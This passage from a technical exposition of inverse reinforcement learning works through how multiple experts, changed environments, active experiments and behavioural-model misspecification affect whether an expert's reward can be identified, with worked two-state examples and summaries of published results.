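These intervals measure sampling error, assuming the normalisation is true. In the two-state example with known transitions, if moving is worth zero in both states, 10,000 visits to each state would give a 95% interval of roughly 76.4 to 77.7% for the probability of choosing "stay" after the exit closes. If the two actions instead average zero in each state, the same log would give roughly 86.9 to 87.9%. A longer log would narrow both intervals but would not bring them closer together.

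## Watching the expert in more than one environment

More demonstrations from the same environment can't identify the true normalisation, because all the rewards that still fit predict the same behaviour there. Those rewards often predict different behaviour in a second environment, so an observer who also watches an expert with the same reward there may be able to recover the reward without an anchor action or any other assumption about its form.

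Behaviour in one environment reveals only differences in action value, which is the sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of future states. A new discount factor or transition law changes the second term but not the immediate reward. With a discount factor of zero, the expert ignores the future, so its choices directly reveal how the actions in each state differ in immediate reward.

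### A second discount factor

In the two-state example, the expert has a discount factor of 0.9, moves from A 80% of the time and stays in B 90% of the time. Suppose the observer also watches a second expert with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. The table shows what four of the earlier rewards, all of which fit the first expert perfectly, predict for the second.

| Reward | Moves from A at $\gamma=0.5$ | Stays in B at $\gamma=0.5$ |
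|---|---|---|
| Log-policy reward | 80% | 90% |
| Exit-bonus reward | 5% | 11% |
| "Stay" is worth 0 in both states | 99.9% | 99.97% |
| "Move" is worth 0 in both states | 72% | 85% |

Under the log-policy reward, both states have the same value, so patience makes no difference. Under the exit-bonus reward, entering B brings an immediate loss of 9.22, which the patient expert accepts only because B is worth 10 more than A. The less patient expert usually refuses. If "stay" is worth 0, leaving A brings an immediate reward of 14.92. The patient expert sometimes waits because it can collect that reward later, but the less patient expert almost never waits.

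### Value-distinguishing environments

Cao and colleagues give a general condition under which two environments settle the matter. Let the environments have discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ and transition laws $P$ and $\tilde P$. They are value-distinguishing if the equations

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

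hold only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. Each side is a potential-shaping term, so the condition means that no change to the reward, apart from adding a constant, is potential shaping in both environments.

Their theorem concerns two soft-optimal experts acting in value-distinguishing environments. If the observer knows both policies, both transition laws and both discount factors, then any reward that fits both experts is identifiable up to an added constant.

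To prove it, set $\lambda=1$ and write the reward once from each expert's policy and value function. Since the reward is the same,

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')=\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s)+\tilde v(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\tilde v(s').$$

Suppose another pair of value functions, $v'$ and $\tilde v'$, satisfies these equations. Subtracting one set of equations from the other removes the logarithms and leaves the equations in the definition, with $w=v'-v$ and $\tilde w=\tilde v'-\tilde v$. One of these differences must therefore be constant. The two rewards then differ only by a constant, which is $(1-\gamma)c$ if $w$ equals $c$ everywhere and $(1-\tilde\gamma)c$ if $\tilde w$ does.

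The two discount factors in the example pass this test. For staying in A and in B, the defining equations are $0.1\,w(A)=0.5\,\tilde w(A)$ and $0.1\,w(B)=0.5\,\tilde w(B)$, so $\tilde w=0.2\,w$. The equation for moving from A then becomes $w(A)-0.9\,w(B)=0.2\,w(A)-0.1\,w(B)$, which requires $w(A)=w(B)$, so only a constant remains free.

The observer can also work back from the behaviour to the reward. Suppose the second expert moves from A 5.07% of the time and stays in B 10.73% of the time. Write $D$ for $v(B)-v(A)$ and $\tilde D$ for $\tilde v(B)-\tilde v(A)$. Comparing the two actions in A, and then comparing staying in B with staying in A, gives

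$$0.9D-0.5\tilde D=\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\log\frac{0.0507}{0.9493}=4.32,$$

$$0.1D-0.5\tilde D=\log\frac{0.1073}{0.9}-\log\frac{0.9493}{0.2}=-3.68.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $0.8D=8$, so $D=10$. The reward is therefore the exit-bonus reward plus a constant. The observer can now predict that the expert will almost always choose "move" in B after someone blocks the exit.

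Comparing the two actions in B gives one more equation, and its left-hand side is again $0.9D-0.5\tilde D$. The log-odds of going to B must therefore change by the same amount in both states. If the second expert moved from A 60% of the time, it would have to stay in B 77% of the time. Any other figure would mean that the experts have different rewards or that the soft-optimal model is wrong. Unlike an anchor, the assumption that two experts share a reward can be tested against their behaviour.

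### A test for any number of experts

The definition of value-distinguishing environments is hard to check directly when there are many states. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent condition that a computer can test. Let $P^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in expert $i$'s environment. With $k$ actions, two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

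$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, one for each unknown value. The required rank is one less, $2|S|-1$, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. Each further expert adds $|S|$ columns and raises the required rank by $|S|$.

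Blocking the exit from B also satisfies the condition, even if the discount factor stays at 0.9. The expert's choices in B then reveal $v(B)-v(A)$, the only missing number. Removing an action, by contrast, gives the observer no new information, because all the rewards that fit the old behaviour already imply the same new behaviour.

If only the discount factor changes between environments, the condition reduces to the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert, provided such a reward exists. This condition fails for the worker who alternates between morning and evening shifts, so watching a more impatient worker on the same schedule would not show whether workers prefer mornings.

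Rolland and colleagues randomly generated 100 pairs of environments, each with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. They also used a 100-cell grid in which a move sends the expert to a random neighbouring cell with some probability. There, they recovered the reward up to a constant from two experts facing probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, and also from two experts with different discount factors in the same grid. The true reward included a separate penalty for each direction of movement, so a method that assumed a state-only reward could not have found it. The algorithm received the experts' exact policies, so these experiments check the algebra but provide little evidence about how much data an observer would need.

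It may be hard to find two experts with the same reward. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert whose environment changes over time, such as an investor in a changing economy. This requires the expert to adapt to each change while its reward stays the same.

### Variables outside the expert's control

Some parts of a reward remain hidden however many experts the observer watches. A state variable is exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, not on the action or the rest of the state. Weather is an example. Suppose a farmer's reward is 5 higher on sunny days whatever she does. This bonus raises the expected return of all her policies equally, so her choices don't reveal it. Watching a farmer in a sunnier region doesn't help, because that farmer can't influence the weather either.

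Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes an exogenous variable, one the experts can't influence, the reward can't be identified even up to a constant, however many experts are observed. Adding a different constant to the reward for each value of the variable leaves every expert's behaviour unchanged. The shift worker's time of day is such a variable. These constants affect predictions only in a new environment where the expert has some control over the variable, such as one where the farmer can move to the sunnier region.

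An observer may therefore be able to predict behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues say that the observed environments generalise to a new one when every reward that fits the observed experts leads to an optimal policy there. They prove that this happens exactly when watching another expert in the new environment would not narrow the set of fitting rewards. The test again compares two matrix ranks, so an observer who knows the new transition law can run it before anyone acts there.

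They tried this on a grid with wind, where each expert faced a different distribution of wind directions. No number of experts identified the reward, but four were enough to predict optimal behaviour under any other wind distribution, and further experts added nothing. They conjecture that four is related to the number of wind directions.

Their other example is a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. With 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, there are 400 states. Two firms that differed only in how much their productivity varied gave a matrix of rank 552, but identification requires 799. This left 248 dimensions of the reward unidentified, including the overall constant. Separate constants for the 20 productivity levels account for only 20 of these, and the rest remain because the two environments are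 otherwise identical. The two firms were still enough to predict the behaviour of a third whose productivity varied far more. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, the same two firms determined it exactly.

Rolland and colleagues prove that watching an expert under two discount factors is enough to predict its behaviour under a third if the transition matrix of at least one action commutes with those of all the others. This means that the order in which the expert takes that action and any other doesn't affect where it is likely to end up. They also give a three-state example without such an action in which the prediction fails.

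### Environments that differ too little

The rank condition is a yes-or-no test that assumes the policies and transition laws are known exactly. An observer with a finite log has to estimate them, and so also needs to know how estimation errors affect the reward. In the two-state example, the condition holds whether the second discount factor is 0.89 or 0.5. But solving for $v(B)-v(A)$ requires dividing by the difference between the two discount factors, which multiplies errors in the numerator by 100 at 0.89 and by 2.5 at 0.5.

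Suppose the log-policy reward is the true one and the observer sees 10,000 visits to each state under each discount factor. With a second factor of 0.5, the standard error of $v(B)-v(A)$ is about 0.07, and the 95% interval for the probability of choosing "stay" in B after the exit closes runs from 89 to 91%. With a second factor of 0.89, the standard error is about 2.6 and the interval runs from about 9 to 99.9%. The observer would need roughly 1,500 times as much data at 0.89 to match the precision at 0.5.

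For larger problems, Cao and colleagues recommend checking the singular values of the linear system, which measure how strongly it responds to changes in the unknowns in different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the free constant. If the second smallest is much smaller than the largest, small errors in the policies can produce large errors in the reward.

Errors in the transition laws can also make the rank test misleading, because a slight random error usually gives a matrix full rank even when the true matrix lacks it. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safer test. If every estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one in spectral norm, the true environments identify the reward whenever the second smallest singular value of the estimated system exceeds

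$$\epsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2).$$

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) use principal angles between environments to bound the loss from using a recovered reward under new dynamics. In the two-state example, leaving aside the added constant, the rewards that fit one expert form a line, and two experts give two lines that cross at the true reward. The principal angle is the angle between these lines, which is about 15 degrees for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and about 0.3 degrees for 0.9 and 0.89. If the observer knows each line only to within a distance $\epsilon$, the recovered reward can be as far as $\epsilon/\sin(\theta/2)$ from the truth, where $\theta$ is the angle. That is about 7 times $\epsilon$ for the first pair of discount factors and 360 times for the second.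 Blocking the exit gives an angle of 32 degrees and an error of at most 3.6 times $\epsilon$. With more states, the lines become higher-dimensional spaces, and principal angles describe their relative orientation.

When the angle is small, the reward is hard to identify, but a wrong reward can still predict the expert's behavior well in both environments. At a discount factor of 0.89, the exit-bonus reward predicts that the expert moves from A 78% of the time and stays in B 89% of the time, close to the 80% and 90% that the log-policy reward predicts. An observer who chose the wrong reward would hardly notice in that environment, but their predictions would be badly wrong once the exit closed.

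### Choosing the environments

An observer who designs the environments can choose much more informative ones. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an "omnipotent experimenter" who can give the expert any transition law on a fixed set of states. If the expert is perfectly optimal and the reward depends only on the state, the experimenter can recover the reward to within $\epsilon$ after on the order of $\log(d/\epsilon)$ experiments, where $d$ is the number of states. Cao and colleagues point out that the reward is recovered only up to scale as well as an added constant, because doubling all rewards doesn't change how an optimal expert behaves.

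A perfectly optimal expert reveals only which option is better, so the experimenter must infer the size of a reward from where the expert's preference changes. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, the expert prefers to travel to state $y$ rather than $x$ when $y$ is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the expert collects each reward once, on arrival, the reward at $y$ must be at least $0.9^7$, or 48%, of the reward at $x$.

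The number of experiments can be small because the experimenter can find a state's reward by bisection. The experimenter offers the expert a choice between a middling state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the expert takes the gamble, the experimenter lowers the chance of the best state, and if not, raises it. Each answer halves the range in which the middling state's reward can lie, so ten answers locate it to within about a thousandth of the gap between best and worst. One environment can include such choices for many states at once. If the expert is soft-optimal, the experimenter needs far fewer environments, often just two, because the frequency of each choice already shows how much better one action is than another.

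### Another player as the environment

Someone who interacts with the expert can sometimes change the expert's environment without altering any physical dynamics. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it. In their main application, the leader is a ranger service that chooses how often to use each patrol route, and the follower is a poacher who chooses where to hunt.

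Let the leader choose action $a$ with probability $\mu(a)$, and let $r_2(a,b)$ be the follower's reward when it chooses $b$. The follower is soft-optimal with entropy weight $1/\eta$, so it chooses $b$ with probability

$$\nu_\mu(b)=\frac{\exp\big(\eta\sum_a\mu(a)\,r_2(a,b)\big)}{\sum_{b'}\exp\big(\eta\sum_a\mu(a)\,r_2(a,b')\big)}.$$

The follower responds only to its reward averaged over the leader's actions. Watching it respond to one fixed leader policy $\mu$ therefore reveals how this average differs between the follower's actions, but not how the reward depends on each leader action. Each new policy weights the leader's actions differently and so adds new equations. These equations always leave undetermined any part of the reward that depends only on the leader's action $a$. The follower has no control over $a$, so adding such a term never changes its response, just as a bonus for sunny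 days doesn't change the farmer's.

A ranger service needs to estimate the poacher's reward only well enough to choose a good patrol policy. Bergerault and colleagues therefore measure how much the leader (here, the ranger service) loses by using the policy that is best under the estimated reward. They prove that this loss can be large even with unlimited data on how the follower (the poacher) responds to a single leader policy.

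The proof uses a game with two actions for each player, in which the leader earns 1 if the follower chooses $b_1$ and 0 otherwise. Take $\eta=2$ and suppose the leader has so far played $a_1$ half the time. One possible follower likes $b_1$ more when $a_1$ is more common, and the other likes it less. At an even mix both are indifferent, so both choose $b_1$ half the time. If the leader switched to always playing $a_1$, the first follower would choose $b_1$ 73% of the time and the second only 27%. The leader can't tell from the old log which follower it faces, and any policy it picks earns at least 0.23 less than it could have against one of them. The same construction works for any single policy the leader has used.

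Their algorithm varies the leader's policy to learn the follower's reward, which is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. After each follower response, it re-estimates the weights by maximum likelihood and then picks the leader policy whose response should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. A policy is informative if the follower's likely choices under it differ widely in their features, because a choice among options with the same features gives no information about the weights.

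After an initial exploration phase and $K$ further responses, the leader's loss is at most of order $d/\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on $\eta$ and the size of the weights. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below the order of $\sqrt{d/K}$ in every game, so the dependence on $K$ is the best possible, but the two bounds differ by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. They also state an upper bound of order $\sqrt{d/K}$ on the average loss, which would close the gap, but it doesn't follow from the theorem they derive it from. The guarantee requires the observer to know $\eta$ and the features, and the length of the exploration phase grows exponentially with $\eta$ times the bound on the weights.

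Bergerault and colleagues tested the active algorithm on a simulated version of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, built from records of elephant movements. The rangers had 23 patrol schedules and the poacher had 23 places to hunt. Across 50 runs with up to 1,600 observed poacher choices, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative. The closest alternative used the poacher's responses to a patrol policy that was already optimal, and did almost as well on the task for which that policy was optimal. The active algorithm's advantage was clearer when the rangers' goals changed and they reused the learned reward to plan new patrols.

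This experiment doesn't test the impossibility result, because the poacher's reward had only three features. Under a fixed patrol policy, 23 hunting places give 22 equations for three weights, which is usually enough to identify them. Choosing patrols actively therefore helped mostly by letting the rangers learn more from a limited number of observations. A second experiment used a game in which only one leader action revealed anything about the follower's reward. Methods that chose leader policies at random fell further behind as the number of uninformative actions grew.

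In all of these games, the leader commits to a policy, the follower responds, and the round ends with no state carried over to the next. Bergerault and colleagues leave games with changing states as an open problem, because the leader would also have to steer the game into states where the follower's choices are informative.

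## When the assumed model of the expert is wrong

Watching an expert in a second environment helps only if the observer knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. So far we have assumed that the expert is optimal or soft-optimal, has a known discount factor and understands the environment correctly. Real people procrastinate, misjudge probabilities and act out of habit, so these models are always misspecified to some degree. An observer who relies on them may mistake an expert's error for a preference.

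### Any reward fits if the planner is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn from behaviour without assuming a behavioural model. They use the term "planner" for a rule that turns a reward into a policy. If $p$ is the planner, $R$ the reward and $\pi$ the observed policy, the observer learns from the log only that $p(R)=\pi$. Every reward satisfies this equation for some planner, because one possible planner returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

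Three pairs, which they call degenerate, fit any policy that takes a single action in each state.

| Expert | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the expert takes, 0 for the others |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the expert takes, 0 for the others |
| Indifferent | Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for every action |

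An expert who always goes through the right-hand door may like that door, may hate it and always act against its own preferences, or may not care which door it uses and go right by habit. Locking the door would hurt the first expert, help the second and make no difference to the third. Observing the expert in new environments doesn't show which explanation is correct, because all three fit whatever the expert does there.

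A helper who wants to act on the expert's behalf therefore has no safe policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about rewards between −1 and 1 to show that, for any policy the helper chooses, that policy's shortfall under some reward is at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy and any reward.

### Why simplicity is not enough

When several explanations fit equally well, it is natural to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

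A program that outputs a planner and a reward needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to output the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three degenerate pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. This assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. One could contrive a language that gives the true pair a one-character name.

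Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the last step is a conjecture. They argue that any pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the policy, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to quantify such biases in every situation. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

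For the indifferent expert, the conclusion depends on this conjecture. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so a degenerate pair only 20 bits longer than the true pair would get about a millionth of the true pair's weight. A degenerate pair can therefore be close to the minimum length and still get far less weight than the true pair. If the true pair were the shortest description of the policy, as it might be for a simple game-playing program, the prior could favour it.

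Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward from its opposite. This argument doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent expert, because that expert just runs the policy. If we required the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, an explanation could still treat the expert as indifferent in some states and as rational in the rest, with a reward built to fit its behavior there.

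### Assumptions that exclude the degenerate pairs

The soft-optimal model assumes that the entropy weight $\lambda$ is positive, which rules out the anti-rational expert. We can't confirm this assumption from the log, because reversing the signs of both the reward and $\lambda$ leaves the policy unchanged.

Assuming that the planner responds to the reward rules out the indifferent expert. A reward built to fit the demonstrations is harder to rule out. If the reward is 1 for each action the expert takes and 0 for the others, the expert is optimal at every discount factor. For a soft-optimal expert, the reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ fits in the same way. Assuming that the expert is rational therefore does not exclude such rewards, and excluding them requires either a second environment or assumptions about the reward.

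We can support assumptions about the planner by watching people do tasks whose reward is known. If we ask someone to reach a marked exit, an indifferent planner ignores the request and an anti-rational one avoids the exit. But we must still assume that the person wants to do as we ask and plans the same way when pursuing their own goals. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues use declared limits on each demonstrator's shortfall, which also exclude many opposite rewards, but we need a basis for those limits too.

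Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Examining how the expert makes decisions may help identify its reward. In one example, Alice calls Bob's bet in poker. She may want the money and estimate from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he probably will. The two rewards are opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could see whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour, provided we knew what each part of the procedure represented.

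### Which errors are harmless

Observers usually assume a behavioural model, so they need to know how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Let $f$ be the model the observer assumes and $g$ the rule the expert follows. The observer sees the policy $g(r^*)$ and chooses a reward $\hat r$ for which $f(\hat r)=g(r^*)$. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) defines $f$ as robust to $g$ if every such $\hat r$ is equivalent to $r^*$, $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can, and the observer would infer a reward equivalent to the true one if the expert followed $f$.

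Two rewards can be called equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which errors are harmless by each standard. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*$ is the ordinary optimal action value. Unlike a soft-optimal expert, it ignores the randomness of its own future actions.

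| Assumed model | Harmless for finding the optimal policies | Harmless for ranking all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, using all optimal actions | No error | No error |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Soft-optimal | A wrong $\lambda$, and other errors with no simple description | A wrong $\lambda$ |

Suppose three doors are worth 10, 9 and 0, and the expert takes the best door 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly identifies the best door but concludes that the other two are equally good. This error is harmless while the best door is open, but if it closes, the observer has no reason to choose the door worth 9 over the door worth 0.

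No model in the table tolerates an error in the discount factor or the transition law. In this first paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that small errors would still give similar rewards, and they tested this in their next paper.

### Small errors in the discount factor

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards instead of only testing whether they are equivalent. They first replace each reward with the one that has the smallest sum of squares among those that differ from it only by potential shaping or by how the reward is split among possible next states. They then scale both to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For most pairs of rewards, it is about 0.5.

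They call a model $\epsilon$-robust if the inferred reward is always within $\epsilon$ of the true one. They prove that a model that ignores potential shaping, as the usual ones do, isn't $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5 if its discount factor is even slightly wrong. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

This happens because potential shaping cancels out only at the discount factor it was calculated for. The two-state example, where the expert moves from A to B 80% of the time and stays in B 90% of the time, shows how quickly this matters. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but the true one is 0.89. Each reward in the table fits the behaviour perfectly at 0.9, and the last two columns give the behaviour it predicts at 0.89.

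| Assumed value of B minus value of A | Reward for moving from A to B | Moves from A at 0.89 | Stays in B at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | −9.2 | 78% | 89% |
| 100 | −90.2 | 56% | 74% |
| 1,000 | −900.2 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

An observer who also plans with 0.9 never notices the mistake, because planning then reproduces the expert's exact policy in every row. The mistake matters when someone plans with the inferred reward and the correct discount factor. In the bottom row, correcting the discount factor by 0.01 changes the policy from preferring B to almost never going there.

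The theorem concerns the worst case, and the reward in the bottom row is odd. Under it, the expert gives up 900 to enter B because of what it can collect there later. An observer who could exclude such rewards might get a useful guarantee, as Skalse and Abate point out, but the remaining rewards would have to include the true one. Limiting the size of rewards isn't enough, because the effect of shaping depends on its size relative to the differences between actions. If the expert is nearly indifferent between two actions, even modest shaping can reverse their order. In practice, the error may also be much larger than 0.01, since estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

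Errors in the observed policy cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any behavioural model that changes continuously with the reward, two rewards can rank policies in almost opposite orders and still produce arbitrarily similar expert policies. For example, a tiny reward and its negative both lead a soft-optimal expert to choose almost at random. Every finite log gives a slightly wrong policy, so it can't guarantee a small distance between the inferred and true rewards either. But if the expert is nearly indifferent because the stakes are low, choosing the wrong action in the same environment loses little reward.

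### Errors in the transition law

Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee below 0.5 is possible when the transition law is even slightly wrong, either. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a grid whose opposite edges are joined. In the slippery version, trying to move right takes the agent right, up-right, or down-right with equal probability. In the other version, every move goes where the agent intends.

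Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these three outcomes, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1 in the slippery grid, so an expert there behaves the same under either. In the other grid, moving right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

This example needs rewards that depend on the next state, but the problem remains when they depend only on the state and action. Let $P^E$ be the transition law that the expert uses to plan, and $P^O$ the law that the observer assumes the expert uses. If the expert's true reward is $r$ and its value function is $v$, then

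$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P^E(s'\mid s,a)-P^O(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,v(s')$$

is a reward that fits the behaviour under $P^O$. To check this, add the discounted future value under $P^O$ to both sides. The terms in $P^O$ cancel on the right, leaving the action value that the expert actually used. The policy is therefore the same. The error in the reward is again small if $v$ is nearly the same in all states and can be large if it isn't.

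### Wrong beliefs or different preferences

The formula also applies when the observer knows the environment and the expert doesn't. $P^E$ then describes what the expert believes. Rawat and Rust describe both econometric and machine learning methods as inferring preferences from choices that maximise expected reward given the person's beliefs about their consequences. If the observer wrongly assumes that those beliefs are correct, the inferred reward will contain the error.

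A new expert in the two-state environment, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, earns 1 for each step that starts in B and nothing for each step that starts in A. Moving from A always works, but the expert believes that it fails half the time and leaves the expert in A. With correct beliefs, the expert would move from A 71% of the time and stay in B 71% of the time. The false belief lowers the first figure to 66% and raises the second to 79%.

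An observer who assumes the expert's beliefs are correct can explain the same behaviour exactly by adding a penalty of 0.67 for moving out of A. An expert who thinks the move often fails therefore behaves just like one who dislikes making it. But if both learned that the move always works, the first would move from A 71% of the time, while the second would stay at 66%.

The observer can recover the belief if they know that the reward depends only on the state and that the expert is right about every other transition. Let $q$ be the believed chance that moving from A works, and let $D$ be the value of B minus the value of A. The log-odds of going to B are $0.9qD=0.67$ from A and $0.9D=1.34$ from B, so $q=0.5$. An observer who assumed that $q=1$ would find that no state-only reward fits, and might wrongly conclude that the expert cares about the actions themselves.

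Games offer a better opportunity because their rules define success. Rawat and Rust give chess as an example of a known reward, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A tennis server wants to win the point, so we can treat winning it as worth 1 and losing it as worth 0, and solve for the server's beliefs instead of the reward.

Suppose a player serves wide 60% of the time and down the middle 40%. If $\lambda=0.1$, the player must believe that serving wide raises the chance of winning the point by $0.1\times\log 1.5$, or about 4 percentage points. If the player actually wins 62% of points after a wide serve and 66% after a serve down the middle, the player overestimates the advantage of serving wide by about 8 points.

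Unlike the earlier calculations, this one depends on the choice of $\lambda$. The observer can normally set $\lambda$ to 1 because the reward has no fixed scale, but here the reward is measured as the probability of winning, which fixes its scale. If $\lambda$ were 0.2, the same choices would imply an error of 12 percentage points. The player may also care about something other than winning the point, such as sparing a sore shoulder, in which case part of the apparent error is a preference.

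Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a flexible reward can also absorb the effects of observation errors, unavailable alternatives and congestion in studies of travel. If a road is closed and the observer doesn't know it, every driver seems to dislike that road. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that errors about which options a person had can be catastrophic.

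### A shorter horizon than the expert's

When demonstrations are scarce, a wrong discount factor can work better than the expert's true one. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who chooses a discount factor $\gamma$ below the expert's true factor $\gamma_0$ and uses it both to infer the reward and to plan. They argue that looking less far ahead limits the policies the observer can end up with, which reduces overfitting.

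Their main theorem bounds how much value the resulting policy loses, measured under the true reward and discount factor. With $N$ independent state-action pairs from a perfectly optimal expert, rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}\;+\;\frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}\,r_{\max}.$$

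Here $\Pi_\gamma$ is the set of policies that are optimal for some allowed reward at discount factor $\gamma$. The first term comes from estimating the reward with limited data and grows with $\gamma$. The second comes from planning with the wrong discount factor and vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. This suggests that an intermediate $\gamma$ is best.

The argument about overfitting requires $\Pi_\gamma$ to grow with $\gamma$. Xu and colleagues state that this set contains only one policy at $\gamma=0$ and nearly all policies as $\gamma$ approaches 1. They allow every reward that has a single best immediate action in each state, but the claim about $\gamma=0$ holds only if all the allowed rewards share the same best actions. Otherwise, any deterministic policy is optimal at every discount factor under the reward that gives 1 for that policy's actions and 0 for all others, so the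 set has the same size at every $\gamma$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ still favours a shorter horizon.

The bound is also too loose to determine which discount factor to use. With $\gamma_0=0.99$, no policy's loss can exceed $100\,r_{\max}$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the second term alone is $90\,r_{\max}$. With 100 states, 100 observed pairs and $\delta=0.05$, the first term adds at least $39\,r_{\max}$, even if $\Pi_\gamma$ contains only one policy.

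The experiments provide better evidence. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of task, each with a true discount factor of 0.99 and 10 randomly generated environments. Two were grids with rewards only at a few goals, one with 100 cells and four goals and the other with 225 cells and six. In the other two, the reward depended on nearby objects, linearly in one and nonlinearly in the other. They tested a version of Ng and Russell's linear programme and a maximum-entropy method, and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's.

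The best discount factor was below 0.99 for both methods, on all four tasks and with every amount of data. With little data, raising the discount factor usually reduced the number of wrong actions at first, then increased it sharply. The best value also changed as the amount of data grew. It started high, because looking ahead helped the observer guess what to do in states the expert hadn't visited. It then dropped as overfitting became the larger problem, and rose again when there was enough data to limit overfitting.

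An observer can find a good discount factor without knowing the true one. Xu and colleagues drew 20 candidates between 0 and 0.99, inferred a reward with each from 80% of the expert's data, and kept the candidate whose policy made the fewest mistakes on the remaining 20%. This did almost as well as choosing the discount factor by checking the expert's action in every state, and consistently better than using 0.99.

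However, fewer wrong actions don't necessarily mean a more accurate reward. Xu and colleagues used the same shortened horizon to infer the reward and to plan, and they tested the policy in the environment where the expert had acted. A wrong discount factor does the least harm under those conditions. Their results support using a shorter horizon for imitation, but don't show that the inferred rewards would predict the expert's behaviour after the environment changed.

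## Imitation as a game against an unknown reward

An imitator that stays in the expert's environment doesn't need an accurate estimate of the reward. If it does as well as the expert under every reward the observer considers possible, it also does as well under the true one.

### The worst imitation gap

The imitator doesn't know which reward in the class $\mathcal R$ is the true one, so it chooses the policy whose largest imitation gap over the whole class is smallest:

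$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\big[J_r(\pi^E)-J_r(\pi)\big].$$

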